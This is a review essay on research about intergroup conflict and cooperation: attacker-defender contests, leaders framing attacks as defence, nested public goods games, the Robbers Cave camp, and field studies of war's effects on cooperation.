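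The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Attackers' contributions became more alike when they decided in turn, but not in the final round. Across the experiments, groups whose members gave similar amounts won more often, but the correlation was modest, at 0.30. De Dreu and Gross also report that in contests between two individuals, where the attacker has nobody to coordinate with, attackers won about 34% of the time, close to the 35% for groups whose members decided in turn. That would fit the idea that a coordination problem makes attacking groups win about a third fewer contests, although the contests differed in other ways too. It also means that defenders have a large advantage even when attackers don't need to coordinate. De Dreu and Gross attribute much of this advantage to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same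 size.

A newer analysis suggests that attackers also benefit from being hard to predict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, studied 528 people who played 24 rounds of the three-against-three contest. Attackers won more often when their contributions varied more from round to round, while defenders did better when their contributions were steadier and followed what the attackers had just done. But attackers who sometimes contribute a lot will also have more variable contributions, so the large contributions, rather than surprise, may explain their wins.

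Zhang and colleagues had men play only against men and women only against women, so their experiment cannot show, as they also conclude, that men are better at attacking and women at defending. Attackers won 26% of rounds among men and 19% among women, which necessarily means that male defenders lost more often than female defenders. Men may have been better attackers, worse defenders, or both.

De Dreu and colleagues found that attacks also often fail outside the laboratory. About 40% of the hostile takeovers they examined succeeded, as did about a third of hunts by wolves, lions and other group-hunting animals. In 1,296 interstate disputes with a clear outcome, the side seeking change won or obtained a compromise only 18% of the time, and most of the rest ended in stalemate. We can't tell from these figures why attacks fail. States, companies and predators also choose whom to attack and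 when, whereas the attackers in the experiments could not choose their opponents.

### Defenders who leave or pay

The basic contest forces defenders to stay, but people under attack can often flee. In *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave* (2024), Snijder, Gross and colleagues let defenders pay to escape before the fighting started. Attackers could then take money only from those who stayed. According to the researchers' summary, 92% of 122 people said they would leave if leaving cost nothing, but more than 90% said they would stay if it cost over half of their 20 units.

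Many defenders would probably have done better to leave. In the 2016 experiments, defenders kept only about 7 units on average, so they would have been better off even after paying 10 to escape. *Fight or flight?*, an earlier abstract of the research, also reports that defenders stayed when leaving was clearly the most profitable choice.

Loyalty seems to be part of the reason. In a further experiment with 240 people, 72% of defenders left when everyone could leave cheaply, but only 39% did when one or two of their teammates had to stay. About a third of those who chose to stay contributed less than leaving would have cost them, perhaps hoping to benefit from their trapped teammates' contributions. The rest contributed at least that much. Defenders who cared more about others were more likely to stay and contributed more, but attackers spent more in response, which made the conflict more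 wasteful.

Defenders can also try to buy peace. In *Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict* (Reddmann, 2024), 72 pairs of individuals played 15 rounds of an attacker-defender contest with 30 units each. In half the pairs, the defender could give the attacker money before each round, with no guarantee of anything in return.

| Average per round | No gifts possible | Gifts possible |
|---|---|---|
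| Attacker's spending | 16 | 11 |
| Defender's spending | 19 | 12 |
| Rounds won by the attacker | 35% | 34% |
| Attacker's earnings | 19 | 27 |
| Defender's earnings | 6 | 10 |

Both sides earned more when gifts were possible, but individual gifts did not protect defenders. Defenders gave in a fifth of rounds, nearly 9 units on average, which left them less to spend on defence. Attackers did not reduce their spending in those rounds and won 48% of them, compared with 31% of rounds without a gift. Defenders earned about 6 units in rounds when they gave and 11 in the others. When gifts were possible, spending was lower even in rounds without one, so the chance to make peace, or goodwill from earlier gifts, may have mattered more than any single gift.

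The average also obscures how differently attackers responded to gifts. Of the 23 who received gifts, 12 spent more in the rounds when they received one and 11 spent less. In a second experiment, attackers who cared more about other people's earnings were more likely to respond peacefully. A defender who cannot tell which kind of attacker they face takes a serious risk by paying.

Reddmann also let groups of three invest in a productive pool alongside the contest, much as Halevy and colleagues had given players a harmless way to help their teammates. Attackers put less into their pool and more into attacking when the pool's returns were unpredictable, even though the average return was the same. The defenders responded by strengthening their defences, so the attackers gained nothing by attacking more. A peaceful way to make money may therefore do more to prevent conflict if its returns are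 predictable.

### Rivalry with one's own side

People sometimes compete harder against members of their own group than against outsiders. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, ran one-on-one attacker-defender contests with nearly 13,000 people in 51 countries. Participants had 10 units to spend on attacking or defending against someone from their own country, a foreigner, or a stranger of unknown nationality. They spent about a third of a unit more against compatriots, in both attack and defence, although Romano and colleagues had expected them to spend less. The difference was small but was in the same direction in every country. In a follow-up with 552 people in Kenya, participants spent more on defence against members of their own ethnic community, but not significantly more on attack.

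People who attack their compatriots more than foreigners can still be loyal to them. In one of the British follow-ups, participants trusted compatriots with more money than they did foreigners, but also spent more on attacking compatriots. The effect was stronger among people who felt they competed with compatriots for scarce resources. Participants were also fighting for themselves, so attacking a compatriot did not weaken a team that faced a common enemy.

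The final experiment came closer to that situation by putting people in groups of four. Participants gave more to their own group when groups competed for a bonus. But when they could then pay to reduce other people's earnings, they were harsher on teammates than on outsiders if the target had earned less than they had. They were harsher on outsiders only if the target had earned more. Competition between groups can therefore increase contributions without ending the struggle for status inside each group.

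### When both sides think they are defending

Experimenters decide who attacks and who defends, but in real conflicts people may disagree about which side is which. De Dreu and Gross note that people often see the other side as the aggressor and believe they have no choice but to fight back. A group that expects an attack may strike first, and the retaliation then seems to confirm its fears. The two sides may also dispute the starting point, since both may want to change the current borders and regard their own claim as rightful. De Dreu and Gross also acknowledge that roles can change as groups gain or lose resources.

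Leaders have good reason to encourage the belief that their group is defending itself. In *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, Snijder, Gross and De Dreu (2025) examined public justifications for war issued between 1508 and 1941. Of the 120 issued by states that had attacked first, 64% claimed self-defence. Some of those states' leaders may have believed it, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which leaders knew the truth.

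In one experiment, 312 people played in groups of one leader and two followers. Each group attacked in 10 rounds and defended in 10, and only the leaders knew which role their group had. Some leaders had to tell their followers the truth, while others could lie. Leaders who could lie told their followers that they were defending in 39% of the rounds in which their group was attacking. Followers who heard this lie contributed more, and their group was more likely to win.

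Contributions fell over time when leaders had to be honest but rose when they could lie. Attacking leaders earned more when they could lie, while everyone else earned less. The followers had no other source of information, and even the earnings they saw after each round matched what the leader had told them. Lies might work less well where people can check what their leaders say or vote them out.

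This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a conflict between two self-declared defenders. Leaders who were actually defending told the truth 87% of the time, so followers on both sides must often have believed they were under attack. But Snijder and colleagues did not compare those rounds with the others, and the leaders always knew which group was attacking. No experiment seems to have tested what happens when both groups, including their leaders, believe they are defending themselves.

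The theory suggests that such a conflict could escalate or end. Defenders spend more when they face more aggression, so two groups that mistake each other's defences for preparations to attack could keep increasing their spending. An attacker, by contrast, would back off from a strong opponent. But if neither side wants to attack, they are in an assurance game, and trust could end the conflict.

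## Choosing between a group's good and everyone's good

Rival groups sometimes need something they can only pay for together. Coastal towns, for example, can spend money on sea walls for their own residents or on cutting the emissions that raise the sea for everyone. Experimenters study this choice with nested public goods, where players can keep their money, give it to a local pool for their own group, or give it to a global pool for all groups. Neither pool harms anyone, whereas one pool in the maximizing-difference version of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma does.

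### What a token is worth in each pool

If a player starts with *e* tokens, puts *l* into the local pool and *g* into the global pool, the player earns

*e* − *l* − *g* + *a* × *L* + *b* × *G*

*L* is the total in the group's local pool, and *G* is the total in the global pool, including the other group's contributions. The marginal per capita returns of the local and global pools are *a* and *b*, which were 0.4 and 0.3 in the earlier example with two groups of four. A selfish player keeps every token. A player who wants the most for their group gives locally, because a token is worth 1.6 to the group in the local pool and 1.2 in the global one. A player who wants the most for everyone gives globally, because a token there is worth 2.4 to the eight players combined.

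Suppose both groups have overcome free riding, so that every member gives away all 20 tokens. Each player's earnings then depend on which pool the two groups choose.

| Earnings of each player | Other group gives locally | Other group gives globally |
|---|---|---|
| Own group gives locally | 32 | 56 |
| Own group gives globally | 24 | 48 |

Members earn 8 more if their own group gives locally, whatever the other group does. The groups therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and if both give locally, everyone earns a third less than if both had given globally.

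Most people care about others to some extent, and more about some than others. *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (Beekman, Cheung and Levely, 2014) models this by giving each player one weight for teammates' earnings and another for outsiders' earnings. If a player values a token for a teammate half as much as a token for themselves, a token in the local pool is worth 0.4 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1 to them, the same as keeping it. They prefer the global pool to either option if they value a token for an outsider at more than about 0.21, so they can care twice as much about teammates as about outsiders and still prefer to give globally.

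### Higher returns and local loyalty

In laboratory experiments, people generally give more to the global pool when it creates more value in total, but tend to give more to the local pool when both create the same total value. *Leveling up?* (Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues, 2019) traces both findings to several earlier studies, including *Only for my own neighborhood?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2003). That experiment had only one independent observation for each set of rules. *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?* (Blackwell and McKee, 2010) later found that people in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan all gave more to the small group's pool than to the large group's.

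People may give more to a local pool because they lose less by doing so, rather than out of loyalty. If a token returns 0.5 to each of four people in the local pool or 0.25 to each of eight in the wider one, both pools produce 2 tokens, but the giver loses 0.5 by giving locally and 0.75 by giving to the wider pool. Gallier and colleagues point out that people who respond to the return per person and ignore the size of the group would give more locally even if they felt no attachment to the local group.

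One experiment tested loyalty among people who had a real group in common, their neighbourhood. Letters went to about 11,000 households in four districts of Heidelberg and Mannheim, and 616 residents took part in the main experiment online. Each had €8 to divide and belonged to a local group of four within a regional group of eight. For every euro contributed, the local pool returned €0.50 to each of its members, while the regional pool returned either €0.25 or €0.50 to each of its members. Some residents were told that the other three people in their local group came from their own neighbourhood, and the others were not told this. The table shows how they divided the €8 on average.

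| Regional return | Knew they were neighbours? | Kept | Gave locally | Gave regionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | €2.34 | €2.78 | €2.88 |
| 0.25 | Yes | €2.26 | €2.92 | €2.82 |
| 0.5 | No | €2.07 | €1.29 | €4.64 |
| 0.5 | Yes | €2.09 | €1.49 | €4.42 |

Doubling the regional return mostly moved money from the local pool to the regional one, since people kept about the same amount. It raised regional giving by €1.76 among residents who did not know about their neighbours and by €1.60 among those who did. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps at least about three times as large, so a modest bias towards neighbours remains possible. Residents who felt most attached to their neighbourhood gave more locally when they knew who would benefit, but they also gave more regionally when the regional return doubled.

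But these residents never had to give up much to help outsiders. When both pools returned 0.5, each neighbour received the same amount either way, so someone who cared only about their neighbours had no reason to prefer either pool. The regional pool also helped four more people at no extra cost. Even so, between a fifth and a quarter of what residents gave away went to the local pool. Some of the German football fans in Weisel and Böhm's study also declined to help outsiders for free. Unlike those fans, many residents didn't know who the outsiders were, so inattention may explain part of the local giving.

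Catola, Guarnieri and colleagues posed a harder choice in *Real-effort in the Multilevel Public Goods Game*. They gave 527 Americans 10 tokens each and set the returns at 0.6 locally and 0.45 globally, the same ratio as in the example above. A global token was worth 3.6 in total, but only 1.8 of that went to the giver's own group, compared with 2.4 from a local token. In the basic version, people still gave more globally than locally.

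That preference disappeared when everyone had to earn their tokens by encoding strings of letters, which took little more than a minute. Global giving fell by about 1.1 tokens, but local giving did not. Catola and colleagues suggest that people felt entitled to money they had worked for, but this does not explain why only global giving fell. Expectations may be part of the reason, since participants expected the other group to give less globally when everyone had worked, and those who expected less gave less themselves.

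Inequality between the groups had less consistent effects. When only one group had to work for its tokens, contributions did not clearly change. But Catola and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Lange and others in which one group received more money than the other. The richer players gave less to the global pool, and the poorer ones gave more to their own local pool.

Other researchers have found more favouritism. In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues found that people chose to help their own group over helping everyone, even when helping everyone would have produced more in total. They did so less when it hurt the other group. Hillie Aaldering and Robert Böhm later introduced a game in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation* (2020) to separate people who help everyone, people who help their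 own group without affecting outsiders, and people who help it by harming outsiders. Ordinary nested games have no pool that harms outsiders, and the maximizing-difference version has no pool that helps everyone, so neither can separate all three.

In the second experiment of *Between-group conflict and other-regarding preferences in nested social dilemmas* (Böhm, Bornstein and Koppel, 2014), even prosocial players' choice between the group's pool and everyone's pool depended on how much contributing to each cost them personally. A person's preference at one set of returns is therefore a poor guide to their choice at another.

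### When a local pool draws money away

None of these comparisons shows what people would have given globally without a local pool. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, tested the effect of local pools with 171 groups of six, each divided into two local groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, every player had one coin to keep or invest. In the first version, players could invest only globally, and all six received 2 coins if at least four of them did. The second version added local pools, which paid each member of a local group 2 coins if at least two of them invested in it. The third raised the global payment to 2.5 coins.

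| | Global pool only | Both pools, equal payments | Both pools, larger global payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins invested globally | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Coins invested locally | – | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Coins kept | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average earnings over the game, in coins | 34.6 | 32.4 | 41.6 |

The local pools drew money almost entirely from the global pool and hardly reduced free riding. But local investment could be as productive as global investment. When the payments were equal, four coins could produce 12 in the global pool and two coins could produce 6 in a local one, or 3 per coin in each case. With only the global pool, six players could earn at most 14 coins between them in a round. With the local pools as well, they could earn 18 if four invested globally and two from the same local group invested locally.

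Players earned slightly less when there were local pools as well as the global one than when there was only the global pool, probably because they split their coins between pools and missed the targets. The global pool reached its target in 71% of rounds when it was the only pool, but in 43% when there were also local pools. Local pools reached their targets only 26% of the time. Raising the global pool's payment restored much of the investment in it. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that the larger payment may have helped players agree on which pool to choose, as well as giving them more to gain.

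Having a local pool also made people feel less close to the other group. Before the first round, players showed how close they felt to each group by placing a circle representing themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with only a global pool averaged 63 for the other local group, while those who also had local pools averaged 47 or 50. They had not yet lost anything to the other group, but they may have seen that its members could contribute too little to the global pool.

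### Which group people have in mind

People's loyalties also depend on which group they are thinking about. In *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, Wit and Kerr (2002) emphasised to some participants that they were six individuals, to others that they were two subgroups, and to others that they were one collective. Participants gave more to whichever level Wit and Kerr emphasised. They cared least about the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups. Wit and Kerr could counteract this by drawing attention to members of either subgroup as individuals, or by giving people another category that they shared with members of the opposing subgroup.

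Real rivalries can have the same effect as an experimenter's emphasis. Beekman and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Gumen in which American students played with members of their own fraternity or a rival one. Students put comparatively more into their local pool when the other group came from a rival fraternity.

In a much larger study published in 2009, Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran a nested game in Iran, South Africa, Argentina, Russia, Italy and the United States. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* reports that each participant divided 10 tokens between envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World". The money they gave away went to participants in later sessions. According to Beekman and colleagues, people put more in the "World" envelope if they or their country were more exposed to globalisation.

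Caring about the world does not seem to weaken local ties. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, found that people in the same six countries who identified with humanity were as committed to local and national goals as to global ones. But neither their identities nor their contact with foreigners was randomly assigned, so generous people may simply be more likely to identify with humanity and to give at every level.

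### Rewards from the other group

Even people who care only about their own group might contribute to everyone's good if outsiders rewarded them for it. *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation* (Gross, Götz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 366 people in Zurich, who played 20 rounds in pairs of three-person groups. Each round, a player could keep a token, put it in a local pool that returned 0.5 tokens to each of their group's three members, or put it in a global pool that returned 0.3 to each of the six players. The player then met someone else, learned what that person had done, and could give up another token to give that person 3.

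Teammates and outsiders have reasons to reward different contributions. A local contribution gives a teammate 0.5 and an outsider nothing, while a global one gives each of them 0.3. Gross and colleagues therefore varied whom players could meet. Some met only teammates, some only outsiders, and some chose between the two each round.

When players met only teammates, global giving declined over the game. It declined more slowly when they met only outsiders, and it rose when they could choose whom to meet. This surprised the researchers, who had expected players to choose their teammates and reward them for local giving. Players did mostly choose teammates, meeting outsiders in only 37% of cases, but when they met an outsider they were far more likely to reward global than local giving. Players who gave globally were also more likely to seek out outsiders, and many said they wanted to encourage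 them to give globally too.

Gross and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate what different strategies would earn in rewards. A player who always gave globally would earn about 0.3 tokens more in rewards per round than one who always gave locally, and 1.3 more than one who kept everything. Before rewards, a token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, 0.5 to one who gives it locally and 0.3 to one who gives it globally. In total, then, global giving earns only about 0.1 tokens more per round than local giving, and about 0.6 more than keeping everything. With slightly smaller rewards or fewer meetings with outsiders, local giving could have earned more than global giving.

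"Mobility" has a narrow meaning here. Nobody changed groups, and players could only decide whose behaviour to reward. Each reward was worth three times what it cost. Gross and colleagues did not test a version without rewards, so the difference between their versions could mean that rewards from outsiders increased global giving, that rewards limited to teammates reduced it, or both.

### Cooperating after a contest, or during one

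A history of conflict might prevent groups from paying for a shared good even when all of them would gain. Beekman and colleagues studied this with 300 participants in Prague, in groups of three. Most first played ten rounds of a contest in which two groups spent money to win a prize. Each group spent the median of its members' proposals, so nobody could free ride. The groups spent about twice the equilibrium amount. These participants then played ten rounds of a nested game, either with the group they had just competed against or with a new one. The rest played the nested game without a contest first.

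The local pool returned 0.5 to each of three people, and the global pool returned 0.33 or 0.5 to each of six. The table shows the share of their money that participants put in each account.

| Earlier contest | Global return | Kept | Local pool | Global pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Against a different group | 0.33 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| Against the same group | 0.33 | 46% | 15% | 39% |
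| Against a different group | 0.5 | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| Against the same group | 0.5 | 48% | 8% | 45% |

Participants gave more locally after fighting the same group than with no history of conflict. When the global return was high, they gave less globally when paired with a former opponent than with a new group, which cost them about 27 units a round out of average earnings of 220. The share they kept for themselves rose by 12 percentage points, while the share they gave locally rose by only 2. At the higher return, past conflict therefore seems to have increased free riding more than loyalty.

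The higher global return raised giving to the global pool by 17 points among groups that had not fought each other, but by only 6 points among former opponents. Beekman and colleagues conclude that a history of conflict makes people less responsive to the benefits of cooperation. But as Gallier and colleagues note, Beekman and colleagues did not test whether the two increases differed, and they had only ten pairs of groups under each set of rules. Former opponents also still cooperated, putting more than twice as much into the global pool as into their local ones even at the lower return.

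The contest ended before the global pool opened, so participants never had to choose between winning and contributing to something everyone needed. Companies or states that race to build AI while sharing its risks would face both decisions at once. There is very little direct evidence on that situation, and *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* describes the evidence on global cooperation as limited even without a contest.

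Suppose the earlier game, with two groups of four and 20 tokens per player, adds a prize of 100 for every member of the winning group. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the tokens in the two local pools. If each group gives *L* tokens locally, one more local token returns 0.4 to the giver from the pool and raises the giver's expected prize by 25/*L*. Selfish players would stop giving locally when these two amounts add up to 1, at about 42 tokens per group, or 10.4 per player, and would give nothing to the global pool. Each could expect to earn about 76 tokens, compared with 98 if everyone gave everything to the global pool and the winner were chosen at random.

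Group-minded players would make the problem worse, because the prize gives them another reason to prefer the local pool. An organiser could instead award the prize according to how much each group gives to the global pool. By the same calculation, selfish players would then each put about 8.9 tokens into that pool and expect to earn about 82.

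## Field experiments and the effects of war

Most players in these experiments were strangers who made a few decisions for small sums. Rivalry may work differently among people who live or work together and care who wins. Field studies come closer to those conditions but give researchers less control, so it is harder to tell what changed people's behaviour.

### The Robbers Cave camp

In 1954, about twenty 11-year-old boys from Oklahoma City went to a three-week summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, without knowing that the staff were running an experiment. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues chose well-adjusted boys from similar families who had never met, so neither old grudges nor differences in background could explain any hostility (*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, 1961).

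The staff kept two groups apart until each had its own leaders, rules and favourite places. They then had the groups, which called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, compete in a tournament that only one could win. The boys traded insults and raided each other's quarters, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

Meanwhile, the boys in each group grew closer. When the staff took them to a crowded public beach near the end of this stage, they paid almost no attention to anyone outside their own group. Competition also changed who had influence. Mason, who cared intensely about winning, became the Eagles' new leader. The Eagles followed him less once the hostility had faded, because he still wanted to do things without the Rattlers.

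Pleasant activities did not make the groups friendlier. The staff brought them together seven times, including for meals, films and firecrackers, but the boys sat apart and threw mashed potatoes at each other. The staff then set up what Sherif and colleagues call superordinate goals, which both groups badly want but can reach only together. For example, they secretly shut off the camp's water at a tank on the mountain, put boulders over the valve and let everyone get thirsty. At first, the boys went back to quarrelling after reaching each goal, but the hostility faded as they worked on more of them.

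The staff asked the boys whom they liked and disliked, after the tournament and again at the end of the camp. The table shows the share of their answers that named someone in the other group.

| | After the tournament | After working on shared goals |
|---|---|---|
| Friends named by Rattlers | 6% | 36% |
| Friends named by Eagles | 8% | 23% |
| Disliked boys named by Rattlers | 75% | 15% |
| Disliked boys named by Eagles | 95% | 47% |

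The water supply resembled a global pool with no local alternative, since neither group could get water alone, whereas players in nested public goods games could always help only their own group. The tournament was also over by then, so the boys did not have to cooperate while still competing for a prize.

At an earlier camp in 1949, the researchers had effectively united two rival groups against a common enemy. They rejected that method in 1954 because it ends one conflict by creating a larger one.

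### Problems with the camp studies

The boys at Robbers Cave went through the same stages in the same order, and there was no similar camp without a tournament. The boys in each group might have grown closer over three weeks even without a rival. The evidence that shared goals ended the hostility is somewhat stronger, because the seven earlier meetings suggest that time and contact alone would not have ended it. But with only two groups, one unusual boy could have affected the whole result.

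The staff also did more to create the conflict than their plan allowed. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) draws on the researchers' notes and interviews with staff and former campers. She reports that the staff supplied matches for burning flags and inflated scores to increase the rivalry. O. J. Harvey, who organised the camp, told her that the staff deliberately let the Eagles win because they feared the boys would go home if they lost.

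A camp held in 1953 did not produce the expected hostility. The boys had made friends as one large group before the staff divided them. When a winning team congratulated its opponents, a counsellor called the boys "soft". Staff pulled down a tent in the hope that its occupants would blame the other group. Sherif later dismissed this camp as a failure, but Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, think it showed that friendship and a shared identity can keep competition friendly.

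The comparison between the camps is only suggestive. Harvey chose athletic boys for the 1954 camp because he expected them to be more competitive, so the camps differed in more than early friendships. The boys at the 1949 camp had also met as one group first, and they still became hostile enough to need uniting. But in Cason, Lau and Mui's laboratory experiment, groups cooperated far more in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma if their members had already played a coordination game together, which is consistent with the result of the 1953 camp.

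Competition may not bring a group closer if its members already know each other well. Tyerman and Spencer's *A Critical Test* (1983) found that solidarity fell within scout troops competing at a camp. Boys who have just met have much more room to grow closer than boys who have been in the same troop for years.

### Orange pickers and political donors

Competition between groups can also increase effort at work. Erev, Bornstein and Galili had groups pick oranges in *Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (1993). Augenblick and Cunha, in *Competition and cooperation in a public goods game* (2014), report that people picked more when the groups competed, and describe the experiment as a field study that resembled a laboratory one. Bornstein and Erev emphasise that the pickers were not interchangeable and could adjust their effort as they worked, whereas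 laboratory players often have identical roles and make a single choice between giving and keeping.

This kind of competition need not be wasteful, because the extra oranges have value. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how that value compares with any prize and the pickers' extra effort.

Augenblick and Cunha studied people deciding whether to give their own money. In 2008, they worked with a Democrat challenging a Republican for a seat in the US House of Representatives. In the last weeks of the campaign, they sent postcards to 10,000 potential donors in Florida, each with one of three randomly assigned messages. One said only that a contribution could make a big difference. Another said that small Democratic contributions had been averaging $28, and the third gave the same figure for small Republican contributions. Both averages were true because Augenblick and Cunha counted only contributions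 below $75 as small.

| Message | People who gave | Average gift from those who gave | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 26 of 3,315 (0.78%) | $67 | about $1,750 |
| Democrats average $28 | 36 of 3,318 (1.08%) | $56 | about $2,000 |
| Republicans average $28 | 48 of 3,321 (1.45%) | $66 | about $3,190 |

The message about Republicans clearly attracted more donors than the message with no figure. But only the comparison between the two messages that mentioned $28 isolates the effect of rivalry, and it provides weak evidence. If those two messages had worked equally well, a gap in donors as large as the one in the table would still have appeared about one time in six. The $28 figure itself may have given people a target, much as the random number did in Jordan and colleagues' experiments.

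Gift sizes hint that donors responded differently to the other party. Half of the donors who read about fellow Democrats gave between $20 and $30, compared with 29% of those who read about Republicans. The latter were more likely to give $50 (35% compared with 19%). Some donors may have wanted to match their own party's gifts but exceed the other's. Augenblick and Cunha are cautious about this pattern because they chose the ranges after seeing the results.

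The experiment also shows only what one side can gain by mentioning its rival. If both parties did this and raised the same extra amount, neither candidate would have a better chance of winning, and both candidates' supporters would have less money.

### Why competition may need repeated dealings

People often cooperate with strangers from their own group even when they will never meet again. One explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups and usually did meet again, so people evolved to treat a new acquaintance as the start of a long relationship. Another is that groups with many cooperative members defeated or displaced more selfish groups. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated both processes in *Super-additive cooperation* and found that neither reliably sustained cooperation alone, but the two together often did.

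In the model, two players start with equal amounts of money. The first can give any of their money to the second, who can then give any of their own starting money in return, and both gifts double in value. If both give all their starting money, each ends with twice as much. But if they play only once, the second player earns more by giving nothing back, so a selfish first player who expects this also gives nothing.

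Each simulated person has an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. Escalators give more than they received whenever they can, so two of them end up giving everything. De-escalators give less than they received, so two of them end up giving nothing. Efferson and colleagues also allow a strategy they call ambiguous reciprocity, which most earlier models left out. Someone who follows it gives more than they received if the partner gave little, but less if the partner gave a lot.

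Ambiguous reciprocity can destroy cooperation because escalators may become too forgiving without anyone noticing. The table compares two escalators in a game where each player has 5 units in every encounter. Both return 5 to a partner who gives 5, but they respond differently to a partner who gives less.

| | Strict escalator | Lenient escalator |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to a partner who gives nothing | 2 | 3 |
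| Gives to a partner who gives 4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Partner's earnings from giving 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Partner's earnings from giving 4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

As long as everyone gives 5, strict and lenient escalators behave identically and earn the same, so lenient ones can become common by chance. Once they do, giving slightly less than 5 earns more. In the simulations, ambiguous strategies then spread, and de-escalators later replaced them, which ended cooperation. This happened whether partners met 100 or 1,000 times. Cooperation survived only when the researchers excluded ambiguous strategies.

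Competition between groups had other weaknesses. Efferson and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 24 people, in which a richer group could defeat a poorer one and replace it. When people met each partner only once, cooperation evolved only if few people could move between groups, the richer group won very reliably, and people moved before they cooperated rather than afterwards. Otherwise the groups became too similar, or people carried away the gains from cooperation before their group could use them to win. A successful group could also compete with its own offshoots, which were just as cooperative and therefore no easier to beat.

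When the simulations included both processes, each made up for what the other lacked. Repeated dealings created groups of escalators, and competition favoured the groups in which cooperation had not yet collapsed. This worked even though only about 4% to 7% of the variation in people's strategies was between groups. In some conditions, combining the processes did not increase cooperation, notably when many people moved after cooperating but before their groups competed.

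In these models, competition changes which strategies survive over many generations. The models do not predict that a group will become more cooperative as soon as it meets a rival.

### Two groups in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues compared these predictions with the behaviour of the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups of farmers living about 30 kilometres apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each participant had 5 kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer, and played the game once. Participants knew only whether their partner was Ngenika or Perepka. Before learning what the first player had given, the second player decided how much to return for every possible amount from 0 to 5 kina.

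First players gave much more to partners from their own group. The odds of giving a larger amount were about six times as high for the 36 people paired with someone from their own group as for the 37 paired with an outsider. Second players generally returned more when they received more. On average, they gave members of their own group more than they had received and outsiders less, although a few gave outsiders something after receiving nothing.

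First players may have given outsiders less because they expected less back. That expectation cannot explain the second players' choices, because second players chose a response to each amount the first player might give. They were less generous to an outsider than to a member of their own group who had given the same amount.

This pattern matches the simulations that combined repeated dealings with competition. Simulations with only one of these processes usually led to de-escalation with everyone. The match does not establish how the behaviour evolved, because people could also have learned to treat outsiders this way from local customs. The experiment found favouritism without a current rivalry, but it did not compare groups in conflict with groups at peace, so it cannot show whether a rivalry would have strengthened the favouritism.

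In *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, Ross and Pisor (2025) mapped friendships and sharing and ran economic games in two Colombian communities with both Afrocolombian and Indigenous Emberá residents. How much people favoured their own group and showed hostility to the other varied between the communities and between individuals. Where people favoured their own group, they seemed to do so because they saw one group as needier than the other, rather than because of group identity itself.

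Shared economic interests may help groups live together for centuries. Ross and Pisor describe research by Jha on places that had been trading ports in the Middle Ages. These places had more mixed populations than elsewhere, yet from 1850 to 1950 they were a fifth as likely to have riots between Hindus and Muslims. Jha attributes this to lasting customs and institutions that grew out of profitable trade between the groups. Like the boys at the camp, the traders had something to gain from working together, though no experimenter had arranged it.

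### Cooperation after war

People who have experienced war often cooperate more with those around them. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and behavioural experiments from more than 40 countries. People exposed to violence tended to participate more in their communities and to behave more generously locally.

Green, in *Violent Conflict and Behavior in Burundi*, dates Burundi's civil war between Hutus and Tutsis from 1993 to 2005. Voors, Nillesen and colleagues (2012), in *Violent Conflict and Behavior*, studied its effects in rural areas and found that people exposed to violence were more altruistic towards their neighbours. They were also more willing to take risks and less willing to wait for a larger reward, so the violence seems to have changed more than their attitude to cooperation.

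Voors and colleagues call their work a field experiment because they took experimental tasks to Burundian villages. Unlike the postcards in Florida, the violence was not random, and armed groups may have attacked some places because of how their residents were organised. Survivors who stayed may also differ from those who died or fled. If half of a village's 100 residents are cooperative and 30 of the others leave during a war, the cooperative share rises from 50% to 71% even though nobody has become more cooperative.

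Even if war changes people, rivalry may not be the cause. War also destroys homes and incomes, and people who have lost their savings may help their neighbours because they expect to need help themselves. A flood could have the same effect without any enemy. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare victims of violence with victims of natural disasters who had suffered similar losses.

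It also matters who benefits from the added generosity. Suppose people who escaped the violence give 4 of 10 coins to a neighbour and 3 to someone from the other side of the war, while people exposed to it give 5 to a neighbour. If exposed people also give 4 to someone from the other side, they have become more generous in general. If they give 3, only their own community gains. If they give 2, the war has made them more loyal to their own side and more hostile to the other. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a game played only between neighbours.

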